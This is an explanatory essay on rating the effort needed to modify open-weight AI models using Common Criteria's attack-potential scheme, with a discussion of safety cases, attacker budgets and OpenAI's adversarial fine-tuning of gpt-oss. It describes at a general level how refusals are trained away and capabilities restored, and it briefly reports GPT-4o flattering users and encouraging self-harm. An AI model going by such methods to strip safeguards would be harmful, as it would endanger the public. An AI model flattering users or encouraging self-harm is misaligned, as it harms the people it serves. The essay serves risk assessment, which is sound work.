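# Rating the effort needed to modify released AI models: the Common Criteria attack potential scheme applied to open weights

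## Released models, their modifiers and the claims that must withstand them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Examples include OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. People often call these models "open source", but most developers don't release the training data or training code, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) uses the narrower term "open-weight". The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the company controls, and users send requests to it over the internet.

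### What a developer gives up on release

A company that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, filter its inputs and outputs, close an abuser's account and withdraw the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* why none of these controls works once the weights are released. Monitoring fails because the model runs on other people's machines and no request passes through the developer. Filters fail because they are separate programs, so users can leave them out even if the developer publishes them with the weights.

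Developers also cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, though existing copies keep working. Similarly, a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, and somebody who wants the flaw will keep the old one.

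Releasing a model's weights lets outside researchers examine it directly and lets a hospital run it without sending patient records elsewhere. But the developer has to take any measures against misuse before the release. Tse and colleagues describe a staged release of GLM-5.3, in which the developer had vetted security partners test the model first, then widened hosted access, and released the weights last. Staging gives a developer more information before it releases the weights, but that release still cannot be undone.

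### Fine-tuning, refusal removal and capability training

Fine-tuning is further training of a model on new data. In its simplest form, a modifier (anyone who changes a released model) supplies examples of the output they want. An algorithm compares the model's output with each example, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats. In another form, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, the modifier's scoring rule grades them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Both forms start from a model that already handles language, so they usually need far less data and computing power than training one from scratch.

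Modifying a model can either remove its refusals or give it new abilities. Refusal removal stops a model declining requests but teaches it nothing new. For example, a model may write good dialogue but refuse whenever a crime novelist asks for a kidnapper's phone call. If the novelist fine-tunes it on some scenes of that sort, it complies, using a skill it already had.

Capability training gives a model knowledge or skill that it lacks, or restores something that the developer removed. For example, a model that saw almost no Faroese in training will try to translate a tenancy agreement into Faroese but do it badly. To improve the model's Faroese, somebody has to collect Faroese text and train the model on it. Tse and colleagues count adapting models to languages that commercial developers neglect among the benefits of open weights.

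Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, its researchers tried to remove the model's refusals and to raise its ability in biology and hacking. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general abilities intact. They then trained it on specialist data and gave it practice with tools such as a web browser. One biology test with long written answers shows why the two effects should be distinguished. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after training it exceeded the human expert baseline. Anyone who saw only those two scores would greatly overestimate what the training had taught the model. On debugging laboratory protocols, where refusals had not lowered the score, the trained model remained below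 the experts.

The kind of modification needed also depends on how the safeguard works. If the developer trained a model to decline questions about a subject but left the knowledge in place, refusal removal is enough to get at it. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, point to thousands of models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, whose safeguards have already been removed. If the developer instead filtered the subject out of the training data, the modifier has to put it back, which may mean capability training or giving the model a textbook at the moment of use. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given the relevant text.

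A modifier's intent is a poor guide to which kind of change has taken place. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals by accident, and Wallace and colleagues point out that training for general science or defensive security can raise dangerous abilities as a by-product.

### Safety cases and inability claims

A developer who believes a model is safe to release needs a way to show it. One option is a safety case, which is used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: objectives the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which all of this holds. The system is presumed unsafe until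 the developer shows otherwise. A list of tests the developer ran would not be enough, because someone must still explain why passing them shows that the system is safe.

Their worked sketch is for a model behind a hosted service. Its objective is to keep the yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million. Its scope includes a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for additional training using over 10% of the computing power of the model's original training. Once progress uses up that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

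Critics say that safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. AI developers are still some way from the standard of the older industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

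*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument for a safety case. The developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures around it prevent one, that it behaves well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers vouch for it. Releasing the weights weakens the last three arguments. A user can discard the control measures, a modifier can train away the good behaviour, and an adviser's assurance would have to be based on something that modifiers cannot remove. The developer therefore has to rely mainly on the argument that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe.

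Clymer and colleagues set out an inability argument in steps:

1. A red team, meaning a group that plays the attacker, works out how people could use the system to cause harm if it were unrestricted, for example after an open release.
2. The team designs harmless stand-in tasks, chosen so that a system which fails them could not carry out the real plans.
3. The system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning aimed at them, and there is reason to think that the fine-tuning would have brought out the ability had it been there.
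4. The system will stay incapable through any changes during the period of deployment.
5. The red team is about as good at finding harmful strategies as real users would be.

Steps four and five are much harder to defend for an open-weight model. Released weights cannot be recalled, so the deployment period has no end. The claim that the red team is "about as good as real users" also depends on who those users are, which has not yet been specified. For example, a red team of six specialists with a month to work is more capable than a curious teenager but much less capable than an intelligence service.

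### By whom, and with what

An inability claim about a released model is the claim that the model cannot give some specified harmful help, even after modification within stated limits. The limits are easy to leave out, but without them the claim has no definite meaning. To use a harmless example, "This model cannot be made to translate contracts into Faroese" is probably true if the person trying is a hobbyist with a free evening, but probably false for the same model if a university department has a large collection of Faroese legal texts and a month of computing time.

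Without limits on the attacker, the claim is false for every model. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can at best make the job sufficiently onerous. Whether it is onerous enough depends on the attacker, so the claim needs an attacker budget: the time, skill, knowledge, data, computing power and money it assumes attackers have.

On an online forum, a commenter asked what attack budget a defence by Rosati and colleagues was meant to withstand. Their 2024 paper had tested it against a single pass of fine-tuning over 10,000 samples, which the commenter thought was tiny. The commenter argued that defenders should plan for a budget of at least $1 million if the worry was enthusiasts unlocking a model, and for 1% to 10% of the cost of training a model from scratch if it was a state or a large terrorist group. One of the researchers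 behind the defence agreed that the tested attacks were very small and said that they had no particular budget in mind. The researcher also granted that a group able to train its own model would not care about such defences, but argued that it was still worth stopping everyone below that level.

A rough calculation with assumed figures shows how far apart these budgets are. For a given model, the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) processed. If each of the 10,000 samples is 500 tokens long, the tested attack processes 5 million tokens. If the original training used 10 trillion tokens, 1% of that is 100 billion, which is 20,000 times the tested attack. A defence could hold perfectly at the smaller budget and be worthless at the larger one, and the phrase "resists malicious fine-tuning" does not distinguish between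 the two.

Published papers vary a good deal in how fully they specify the attacker's budget. Wallace and colleagues are fairly explicit. Their adversary has technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model of gpt-oss's level from scratch. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes protecting a small safety-critical part of the weights and leaving the rest open, assumes only an attacker with "materially fewer resources" than the original training took. This ceiling is sensible because somebody much richer could train a harmful model directly. But $100 and $5 million are both materially less than the cost of training a large model, so two defences of very different strength could fit the description.

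Who the attackers are matters as much as how much effort they make. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users will have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. But these actors can publish the models they modify, and other users can then download them.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that evaluations routinely leave such assumptions about attackers implicit, which makes their results hard to compare. Among the company policies that Zhang collected, a rare exception is that of Magic, an AI coding company, which describes the attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. That description is specific enough to dispute, while the terms other companies use, such as "low-skilled"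 or "well-resourced", are almost too vague to dispute.

### Common Criteria

Computer security has dealt with a similar difficulty for decades, because no lock, chip or program is secure against everyone. Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products. Government agencies from twelve countries, including the US National Security Agency and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, contributed to the current version, which is also an ISO/IEC standard. The "target of evaluation" is a product, or part of one, in a defined version and configuration, such as an operating system, a network device or the chip in a smart card. Common Criteria (2022) distinguishes the developer, who is responsible for the product, from the evaluator, who assesses it against the standard, and the evaluation authority, which runs the scheme in its community and monitors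 the quality of evaluations. In practice, evaluators work in independent licensed laboratories, and a national body issues certificates based on their results. The Common Criteria portal lists 18 countries whose schemes issue certificates and 18 more that only recognise them. Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019 but still recognises them. According to Common Criteria's *News and Events*, its cyber security agency had concluded that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant.

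Attack potential is the part of the scheme that is relevant to released models. The standard defines it as a "measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability", and evaluators score it on five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity and equipment. A laboratory can then report that a smart card resists attackers up to a certain level, without having to claim that it resists them all. An inability claim should likewise state the level of attacker up to which it holds.

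It is unclear whether the method carries over to released models. According to the standard, applying it to inappropriate products or irrelevant security properties can produce meaningless results. It is also designed for products that the developer can correct when new weaknesses are found. Nobody appears to have published a scheme that scores the modification of released models in this way. Such a scheme would be worth having only if rating the five factors made developers state the attacker budget that an inability claim assumes, and if the same score meant the same amount of effort when different developers rated different models.

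## How Common Criteria scores an attack

Common Criteria evaluators score an attack by giving it points on each of the five factors and adding them up. They then compare the total with the level of attacker that the developer says the product resists. The rules are in Annex B of the evaluators' manual, the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). Evaluators use this method to calculate attack potential unless an evaluation authority prescribes another.

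The points below come from the 2022 edition. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) corrects some cross-references in the annex but does not change the points. In March 2026, Common Criteria's *Publications* listed the 2022 methodology, with its latest errata, as the version in use. That May, ISO published a newer edition of its counterpart to the methodology, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), which changed the annex from guidance to a normative part of the document.

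### The five factors

The score covers the whole effort of creating an attack and showing that it works on the product, including building any test equipment. If an experiment succeeds only partly, for example by revealing a few bits of a secret key, evaluators must work out how the attacker would get the remaining bits and count that effort too. They often estimate the later steps and record their reasons, but sometimes they have to carry out the full attack to find out how much effort it takes.

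Evaluators should end up with a step-by-step script for the attack that would work on another copy of the product. Under the general method, they give a single score covering both devising the attack and using the script, but smart card evaluators score the two phases separately.

**Elapsed time** is the total time an attacker needs to notice that a weakness may exist, develop a method and carry out the attack. Evaluators estimate it for the case that is worst for the defender. An attack that takes a day or less scores 0, and each further month adds two or three points. The score stops at 19 once the time passes six months, so an attack that takes ten years scores the same on this factor as one that takes seven months.

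**Expertise** is general skill with the type of product and the type of attack, such as knowledge of internet protocols. A layman has no particular skill. A proficient person is familiar with the security behaviour of that type of product. An expert also understands the underlying algorithms, protocols and hardware, and knows techniques for devising new attacks. The top level, "multiple experts", applies only when separate steps need experts in quite different fields, such as cryptography and physical manipulation of chips. The number of people makes no difference, so ten proficient people still score as proficient.

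**Knowledge of the product** means information about the particular product under evaluation. An engineer who understands payment cards in general has expertise, while one who has seen the circuit layout of this card has knowledge of the product. The levels depend on how closely the developer guards the information:

- Public information is available to anyone, for example on the internet.
- Restricted information is something the developer shares with other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement.
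- Sensitive information stays within specified teams at the developer.
- Critical information is known to only a few individuals, under strict control.

Source code therefore scores nothing if the developer has published it, but may score 7 or 11 if the developer has kept it secret.

**Window of opportunity** measures how much access to the product an attack requires, in time or in number of samples (copies of the product). Samples are counted because attacks on hardware often destroy the device. Access is "easy" if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten samples, "moderate" if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples, and "difficult" if it needs at least a month or at least a hundred samples. The factor scores zero if the attacker needs no access or can get unlimited access without risk of detection.

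The last level of this factor, "none", has no point value. It means that the attack cannot succeed where the product is used because the attacker cannot get enough access. For example, the owner may change a key every week when the attack takes two weeks, or guards may patrol a building too often for anyone to work there unnoticed. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board adds that the patrol example does not apply to a product that attackers can reach over a network.

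Window of opportunity overlaps with elapsed time, but the two can differ greatly. An attacker might work at home for three months and then need access to the product for only ten minutes.

**Equipment** covers hardware and software. Standard equipment is readily available, like a simple attack script from the internet. Specialised equipment, such as tools that measure a chip's power consumption or hundreds of PCs linked over the internet, takes some effort to buy or build. Bespoke equipment has to be specially made, is under controlled distribution or is very expensive. Evaluators also rate equipment as bespoke if separate steps of an attack need clearly different sets of specialised equipment, and as "multiple bespoke" if the steps need different types of bespoke equipment.

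| Factor | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day | 0 |
| | Up to one week | 1 |
| | Up to two weeks | 2 |
| | Up to one month | 4 |
| | Up to two months | 7 |
| | Up to three months | 10 |
| | Up to four months | 13 |
| | Up to five months | 15 |
| | Up to six months | 17 |
| | More than six months | 19 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 |
| | Proficient | 3 |
| | Expert | 6 |
| | Multiple experts | 8 |
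| Knowledge of the product | Public | 0 |
| | Restricted | 3 |
| | Sensitive | 7 |
| | Critical | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited access | 0 |
| | Easy | 1 |
| | Moderate | 4 |
| | Difficult | 10 |
| | None | Attack not possible |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| | Specialised | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 7 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 9 |

Because the points are added together, a higher score on one factor can offset a lower score on another. Replacing a proficient attacker with an expert adds three points, the same as extending an attack from two months to three. Attackers can make such trades to some extent, since skill or better equipment can save time. When several combinations would work, evaluators use the one with the lowest total. For example, if an expert could break a product in five days (6 + 1 = 7 points) and a proficient person could do it in seven weeks (3 + 7 = 10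 points), the attack scores 7.

Expertise and equipment are also related, because skilled attackers can usually do more with equipment than unskilled ones. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board notes an exception when someone else has already built a tool that needs little skill and distributed it freely.

### From points to a verdict

The total places an attack in one of five bands, and the band determines which levels of vulnerability analysis the product can still meet. The standard labels these levels AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5, and the developer chooses which one to claim.

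| Total points | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still meet | Levels it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 | None |

Each band is named for the attacker who can carry out the attack, so a product whose easiest attack falls in the High band resists Moderate attackers but not High ones. AVA_VAN.5 requires resistance to High attackers, which means the product must have no successful attack below 25 points. AVA_VAN.4 requires resistance to Moderate attackers, AVA_VAN.3 to Enhanced-Basic ones, and AVA_VAN.1 and 2 to Basic ones.

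To reach a verdict, evaluators list the possible attack scenarios, calculate a score for each and run penetration tests where they need to check the theory. They then set aside the attacks that failed and look up the score of each one that succeeded. If even one successful attack scores too low for the claimed level, the product fails. In symbols, if the successful attacks score *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ, the product passes only if

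min(*s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ) ≥ *T*

where the threshold *T* is 10 for AVA_VAN.1 and 2, 14 for AVA_VAN.3, 20 for AVA_VAN.4 and 25 for AVA_VAN.5. A product with twenty attacks at 30 points and one at 12 is no better off than a product with only the attack at 12.

In the Board's example, a developer claims AVA_VAN.5 for a product that evaluators then break with an attack worth 21 points. The claim fails because a High attacker could carry out that attack. If the developer had claimed AVA_VAN.4, the same attack would have been acceptable because it would have exposed a residual vulnerability, which is a known weakness that takes more effort to exploit than the assumed attacker can manage.

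Evaluators must report both exploitable and residual vulnerabilities. For each one, they record where they learned of it, which security requirement it breaks and whether an attacker could exploit it where the product is used. They also record the level and points for each of the five factors. This may be the most useful part of the scheme for an inability claim about a released model, because readers can learn much more about the attacker from the five entries than from a total such as 11.

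The minimum covers only the attacks that evaluators thought of and got to work. Someone else may find an easier one, so the lowest score is an upper limit on the effort needed to attack the product. The AVA_VAN levels deal with this partly by requiring a more thorough search as the claim gets stronger. At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators look for known weaknesses in public sources. At AVA_VAN.2 they add an unstructured analysis, and at AVA_VAN.3 they concentrate on the parts of the design that concern them. At AVA_VAN.4 and 5 they must set out a method in advance and work through all the design evidence. From AVA_VAN.3 upwards, the Common Criteria Maintenance Board also expects the search of public sources to include conference proceedings and university theses.

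A claim that a product resists attackers with High attack potential therefore depends partly on how thoroughly evaluators searched for attacks. Two products could both have a lowest-scoring known attack of 26 points, but that score is much stronger evidence of resistance for the product whose evaluators searched methodically.

### The attacker assumed and the effort measured

Developers and evaluators use the table for different purposes. A developer uses it before the evaluation to describe the attackers the product should withstand. This description goes into a security target, the document that states what the product protects and against whom. Groups that write requirements for a whole class of products do the same in a protection profile.

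The developer can name a band, such as Moderate, or specify individual factors, for example by assuming that attackers are experts in the technology with access to specialised equipment. To choose an AVA_VAN level, the developer uses the table to score every attack that must not succeed and takes the highest total. If that total is in the Moderate band, the developer must claim at least AVA_VAN.4.

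Evaluators measure how much effort attacks on a product need. They take the lowest total among the attacks that succeed, and the product passes if that total is above the band the developer said it would resist.

Comparing only the totals can hide a mismatch between the attacker a developer assumes and the attack evaluators find. Suppose a developer assumes experts (6 points) with specialised equipment (4) and a month to work (4), who have only public information and unlimited access. The total is 14, which is Moderate, so the developer claims AVA_VAN.4. Evaluators then find an attack that a proficient person (3) could carry out within a week (1) using standard equipment, but only with sensitive design documents (7). This attack scores 11, so the product fails, even though the assumed attackers don't have those documents. They could mount the attack only if their skill and equipment made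 up for the missing documents, perhaps through reverse engineering.

The total is still useful because it ranks many kinds of attacker on one scale, so a buyer can compare products without studying each attack. But very different attackers can have the same total. A layman working for three months with standard equipment scores 10, as does an expert who needs specialised equipment and less than a day. A developer who wanted to rule out only the first attacker would have to state the factors rather than name a band.

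### Likelihood, harm and motivation

The annex describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but the table has no row for motivation. The Common Criteria Maintenance Board explains that "motivation" can mean three things, all of them hard to convert into points.

Motivation can refer to three things. The first is the likelihood of an attack. High motivation suggests that an attack is coming and no motivation suggests that none is, but it is hard to derive a probability from levels in between. The second is the value of what the product protects, which is subjective because it depends largely on how much the owner values it. The third is how much skill and equipment an attacker is willing to use. A determined attacker may acquire whatever the attack requires, while a well-equipped attacker with little motivation may never try.

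All three matter before scoring starts. A developer who expects determined attackers has a reason to pay for an evaluation and to claim a higher level, and evaluators consider motivation when deciding which methods an attacker might try. Whoever writes a protection profile may even quantify motivation, since they often know where people will use the product. But when evaluators score a specific attack, they count only what is needed to carry it out.

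The score therefore doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do. Suppose one weakness lets people open lockers at a swimming pool, another lets them open the drugs cabinet in a pharmacy, and both attacks score 12. More people will want to open the drugs cabinet, and the consequences will be worse, but the score is still 12. The maker of the cabinet's lock does have a good reason to claim a higher level of resistance, and a 12-point attack may then be enough to show that the lock doesn't meet it. To estimate the risk, you would also need to know how many people could carry out an attack that scores 12, how many of them would try, and what they would do if they succeeded.

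The table also has no factor for luck. If an attack works only when something improbable happens, evaluators may use this to justify a different rating from the one the points give.

### Guessing a pass number

The annex includes one complete calculation, for a system that controls access to a network through terminals in many places. Each user logs in with a pass number of four to six digits, which cannot repeat a digit or contain a run such as 7, 6, 5, 4, 3. Nobody effectively controls who uses the terminals or for how long.

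Evaluators assume the worst case, in which the user has picked a number with only four digits. There are ten choices for the first digit, nine for the second, eight for the third and seven for the fourth:

10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040

Seven of these are rising sequences and seven are falling, which leaves 5,026. The ban on repeated digits rules out some obvious choices, but it also removes nearly half of the 10,000 possible four-digit numbers.

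The terminal locks for an hour after a sixth wrong guess, and the count of wrong guesses goes back to zero after five minutes. A careful attacker therefore makes five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, and never triggers the lock. On average the attacker finds the number after trying half of the possibilities:

2,513 ÷ 60 ≈ 42 hours

Trying all 5,026 would take about 84 hours. That is still less than a week, so it scores the same one point for time. A layman can do it with standard equipment and no inside knowledge, so those three factors add no points. The Board gives a total of 1.

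This total does not quite agree with the table. The example describes access to the terminals as "easy", which is worth one point and would make the total 2. But the annex defines easy access as less than a day, so 42 hours at a terminal would count as moderate and make the total 5. The published total is correct only if access is unlimited, which is probably the best reading because nobody controls the terminals.

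Another inconsistency in the example's verdict is that an attack at 1 point is not rated because it falls below Basic, although the table of bands puts everything from 0 to 9 points in Basic. Neither discrepancy affects the result here, since an attack worth 1, 2 or 5 points fails the product at every level.

With a stricter lock, the rating for access could change the result. Suppose the system allowed only five guesses a day. The average attack would then take about 503 days, which scores 19 points for time. If the evaluator still rated access as unlimited, the total would be 19, which is Moderate, and the product would fail AVA_VAN.4. But the evaluator might reasonably decide that someone who has to keep returning to a terminal for more than a year runs some risk of detection. Access would then be rated difficult, which adds 10 points and brings the total to 29. That is Beyond High, so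 the attack would not prevent the product from meeting AVA_VAN.5.

### How firm the points are

The Common Criteria Maintenance Board describes the values in the table as "not mathematically proven" and offers them as a guide. They may need adjusting for a particular technology or setting, and evaluators should ask their evaluation authority for advice. Some types of product may also need factors that the table leaves out.

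Evaluators may choose intermediate values when a case is near the boundary between two levels. If an attack needs twenty samples, they can give it a score between 1 (easy access) and 4 (moderate access). If a developer has altered a public design, they can score knowledge anywhere from 0 to 3, depending on how much they think the alterations matter.

This flexibility avoids some arbitrary jumps, but it leaves more to the evaluator's judgement, and the bands are narrow enough that a small difference in judgement can change the result. For example, an attack that needs a proficient person (3), specialised equipment (4) and two weeks (2) totals 9, so the product fails at every level. If the evaluator thinks the attack would take three weeks, the time scores 4, the total rises to 11 and the product can meet AVA_VAN.2. There is some dispute about whether different evaluators would arrive at the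 same estimates.

Scoring attacks one at a time can also make a product look stronger than it is, because one weakness can make another easier to exploit. For example, suppose an attack needs an expert (6), two weeks (2) and sensitive design information (7), for a total of 15. A second weakness lets the same expert extract that design information from the product in a few days, which breaks no security requirement by itself. Using both weaknesses, the expert can start from public information and finish within a month. The combined attack scores 6 for expertise and 4 for time, or 10 in total, so a product that appeared to meet AVA_VAN.3 fails it. Evaluators will find this only if they list the combination as a separate scenario.

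## What counts as a successful attack on a released model

An attack score measures the effort of reaching a particular result, so evaluators need to define that result before scoring. "Breaking" a released model may mean getting it to answer a question it used to refuse, or turning it into a competent assistant for a serious crime. An amateur might get the refused answer in an afternoon, even if no specialist could turn the same model into the competent assistant. The five factors would therefore give the two attacks very different totals.

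### What Common Criteria settles before scoring

Under Common Criteria, the developer's security target defines what counts as a successful attack. The developer must define the boundary of the target of evaluation as customers receive it. Evaluators assess nothing outside that boundary, and Common Criteria warns against presenting an evaluation of part of a product as covering the whole. Most products have settings, so the developer also restricts which configurations the evaluation covers. If users may choose between several, each must meet the requirements.

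The developer then lists the threats. A threat consists of an agent, an asset and a harmful action by the agent on the asset. One of the standard's examples is a paid hacker with substantial expertise and standard equipment who remotely copies confidential files from a company network. The developer derives security requirements from these threats, using a standard vocabulary so that buyers can compare products. An attack succeeds if it breaks one of those requirements.

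The developer may also make assumptions about the product's surroundings, for example that it sits in a locked room or that its administrators are trained. Evaluators accept these assumptions without testing them. The developer may not make assumptions about the product's own behaviour, because that is what the evaluation tests.

A model's developer can assume much less, because anyone who downloads the weights controls the environment they run in. That person can ignore the user guide and choose settings the developer never tried. The developer can assume only that the attacker's resources are limited. The permitted configurations must also include every altered version of the weights that an attacker could produce within those limits.

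### Weights, tools, task and threshold

A definition of a successful attack on a model needs to specify the exact weights, the tools and software the attacker may add, the harmful task, and how well the model must do it.

**Weights.** Developers often publish a model in several sizes and numerical precisions. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) states in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that it downloaded the weights and ran the 8-bit version, which the developer seemed to serve to users. It then reproduced two of the developer's published results to check its set-up. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, so their figures differ slightly from those for the released model.

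A model's performance also depends on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. The wording of the instructions can matter too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics tests without a prompt its developer supplied.

The definition of a successful attack must name specific tasks, because "helping with hacking" is too vague to test. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused during CAISI's ten practical tasks in exploiting software flaws. An evaluator could therefore report strong or weak safeguards, depending on which set of tasks defined the harm.

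OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes a test of tacit biological knowledge, which people usually gain only by working in a laboratory. All the models compared scored above 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above 80%, the score that the experts' most common answers would have earned. Either score could reasonably define "expert level", so whether the models reach that level depends on which score is used as the threshold.

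The threshold should also state how many attempts the model gets. OpenAI counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 tries. To estimate the effect of allowing more, Wallace and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

chance of at least one success in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* reflects how similar the attempts are. If they are independent, *α* is 1. If the model tends to repeat its mistakes, *α* is lower and extra attempts help less. For example, a model with a 5% chance per attempt has a 46% chance of succeeding within 12 attempts if they are independent, but only a 16% chance if *α* is 0.5.

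Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. Somebody searching published code for flaws on their own computer could tolerate that many failures, but an attacker targeting a live system would probably attract attention long before then.

A complete definition for the earlier Faroese example might be: "The system translates at least 80 of 100 unseen tenancy agreements into Faroese on its first attempt, without an error that a professional legal translator considers serious. It uses the 8-bit weights published on 1 March, or any version that the modifier makes from them, and has a web browser but no other AI model." An evaluator could score the effort needed to reach that result, and another would know what to repeat.

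### Refusals, withheld knowledge and dangerous performance

Someone modifying a released model may want it to stop refusing, to learn what the developer withheld in training, or to reach a dangerous level of performance. Each goal needs its own score, because success at one may help little with another.

How well a released model resists attack can depend heavily on the attacker's goal. In hacking tests, the released gpt-oss model never refused, so removing refusals took effectively zero effort. The model was fairly resistant to attackers seeking dangerous performance. Even after Wallace and colleagues trained it further on hacking challenges, it could not complete any attack on their simulated networks without hints.

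Developers can also withhold dangerous knowledge from a model. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a newsletter essay, describes the Deep Ignorance project, in which researchers removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The essay reports that the filtered models performed close to random guessing on questions about the subject. Removing such a model's refusals would gain an attacker very little.

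OpenAI also filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some other biology data. To test whether halving the data mattered, Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The two models then did about equally well on biology. A developer who withholds data therefore still has to show that the model lacks the ability.

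Removing refusals matters more when the underlying model is more capable. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They tested two families of models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the gap grew with size. Two releases could therefore have the same score for refusal removal even if a successful attack would have far worse consequences for one than for the other. Counting refusal removal as success can also overstate the danger, since *TamperBench* (2026) reports that some modified models comply with harmful requests but have lost much of their ability to help.

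### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

The gpt-oss study is a rare case of a developer directly testing, before release, whether an attack could reach the goal of dangerous performance. OpenAI's threshold was the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. The researchers covered biology and cybersecurity but left out the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because they thought the model was far from High there and that modest further training would not change this.

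They used reinforcement learning in both domains. For biology, they combined removing the model's refusals with browser practice and specialist data, including exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, they trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles where the solver breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. The model could use a computer terminal and a browser, but they blocked sites that published solutions.

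They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what attackers might get by tricking a closed model.

| Test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on biological threats | Above the 20% baseline | Lower | About equal to all three |
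| Tacit biological knowledge | Between the 63% and 80% baselines | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Below the 54% baseline | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Below the 36.4% baseline | Lower | Clearly higher |
| Professional hacking challenges | No baseline | Lower | Not compared |
| Attacks on simulated networks, no hints | No baseline | Both scored zero | Not compared |

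SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average the trained model did about as well as o3, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

The hacking training produced only a small gain on professional challenges, within the margin of error. The model did not use the browser in 74% of attempts, and many of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches. Several other methods, including training on successful solutions from a stronger model, added no more than four percentage points.

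OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either domain, partly because it had already judged o3 to be below High and the trained model was mostly weaker than o3. o3 therefore stands in for a threshold that outsiders cannot see. METR (2025), an AI evaluation organisation and one of the outside reviewers, asked for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. METR also pointed out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, which made the remaining test, on published protocols, especially important. Readers can therefore check the scores but cannot tell how close they came to counting as a successful attack.

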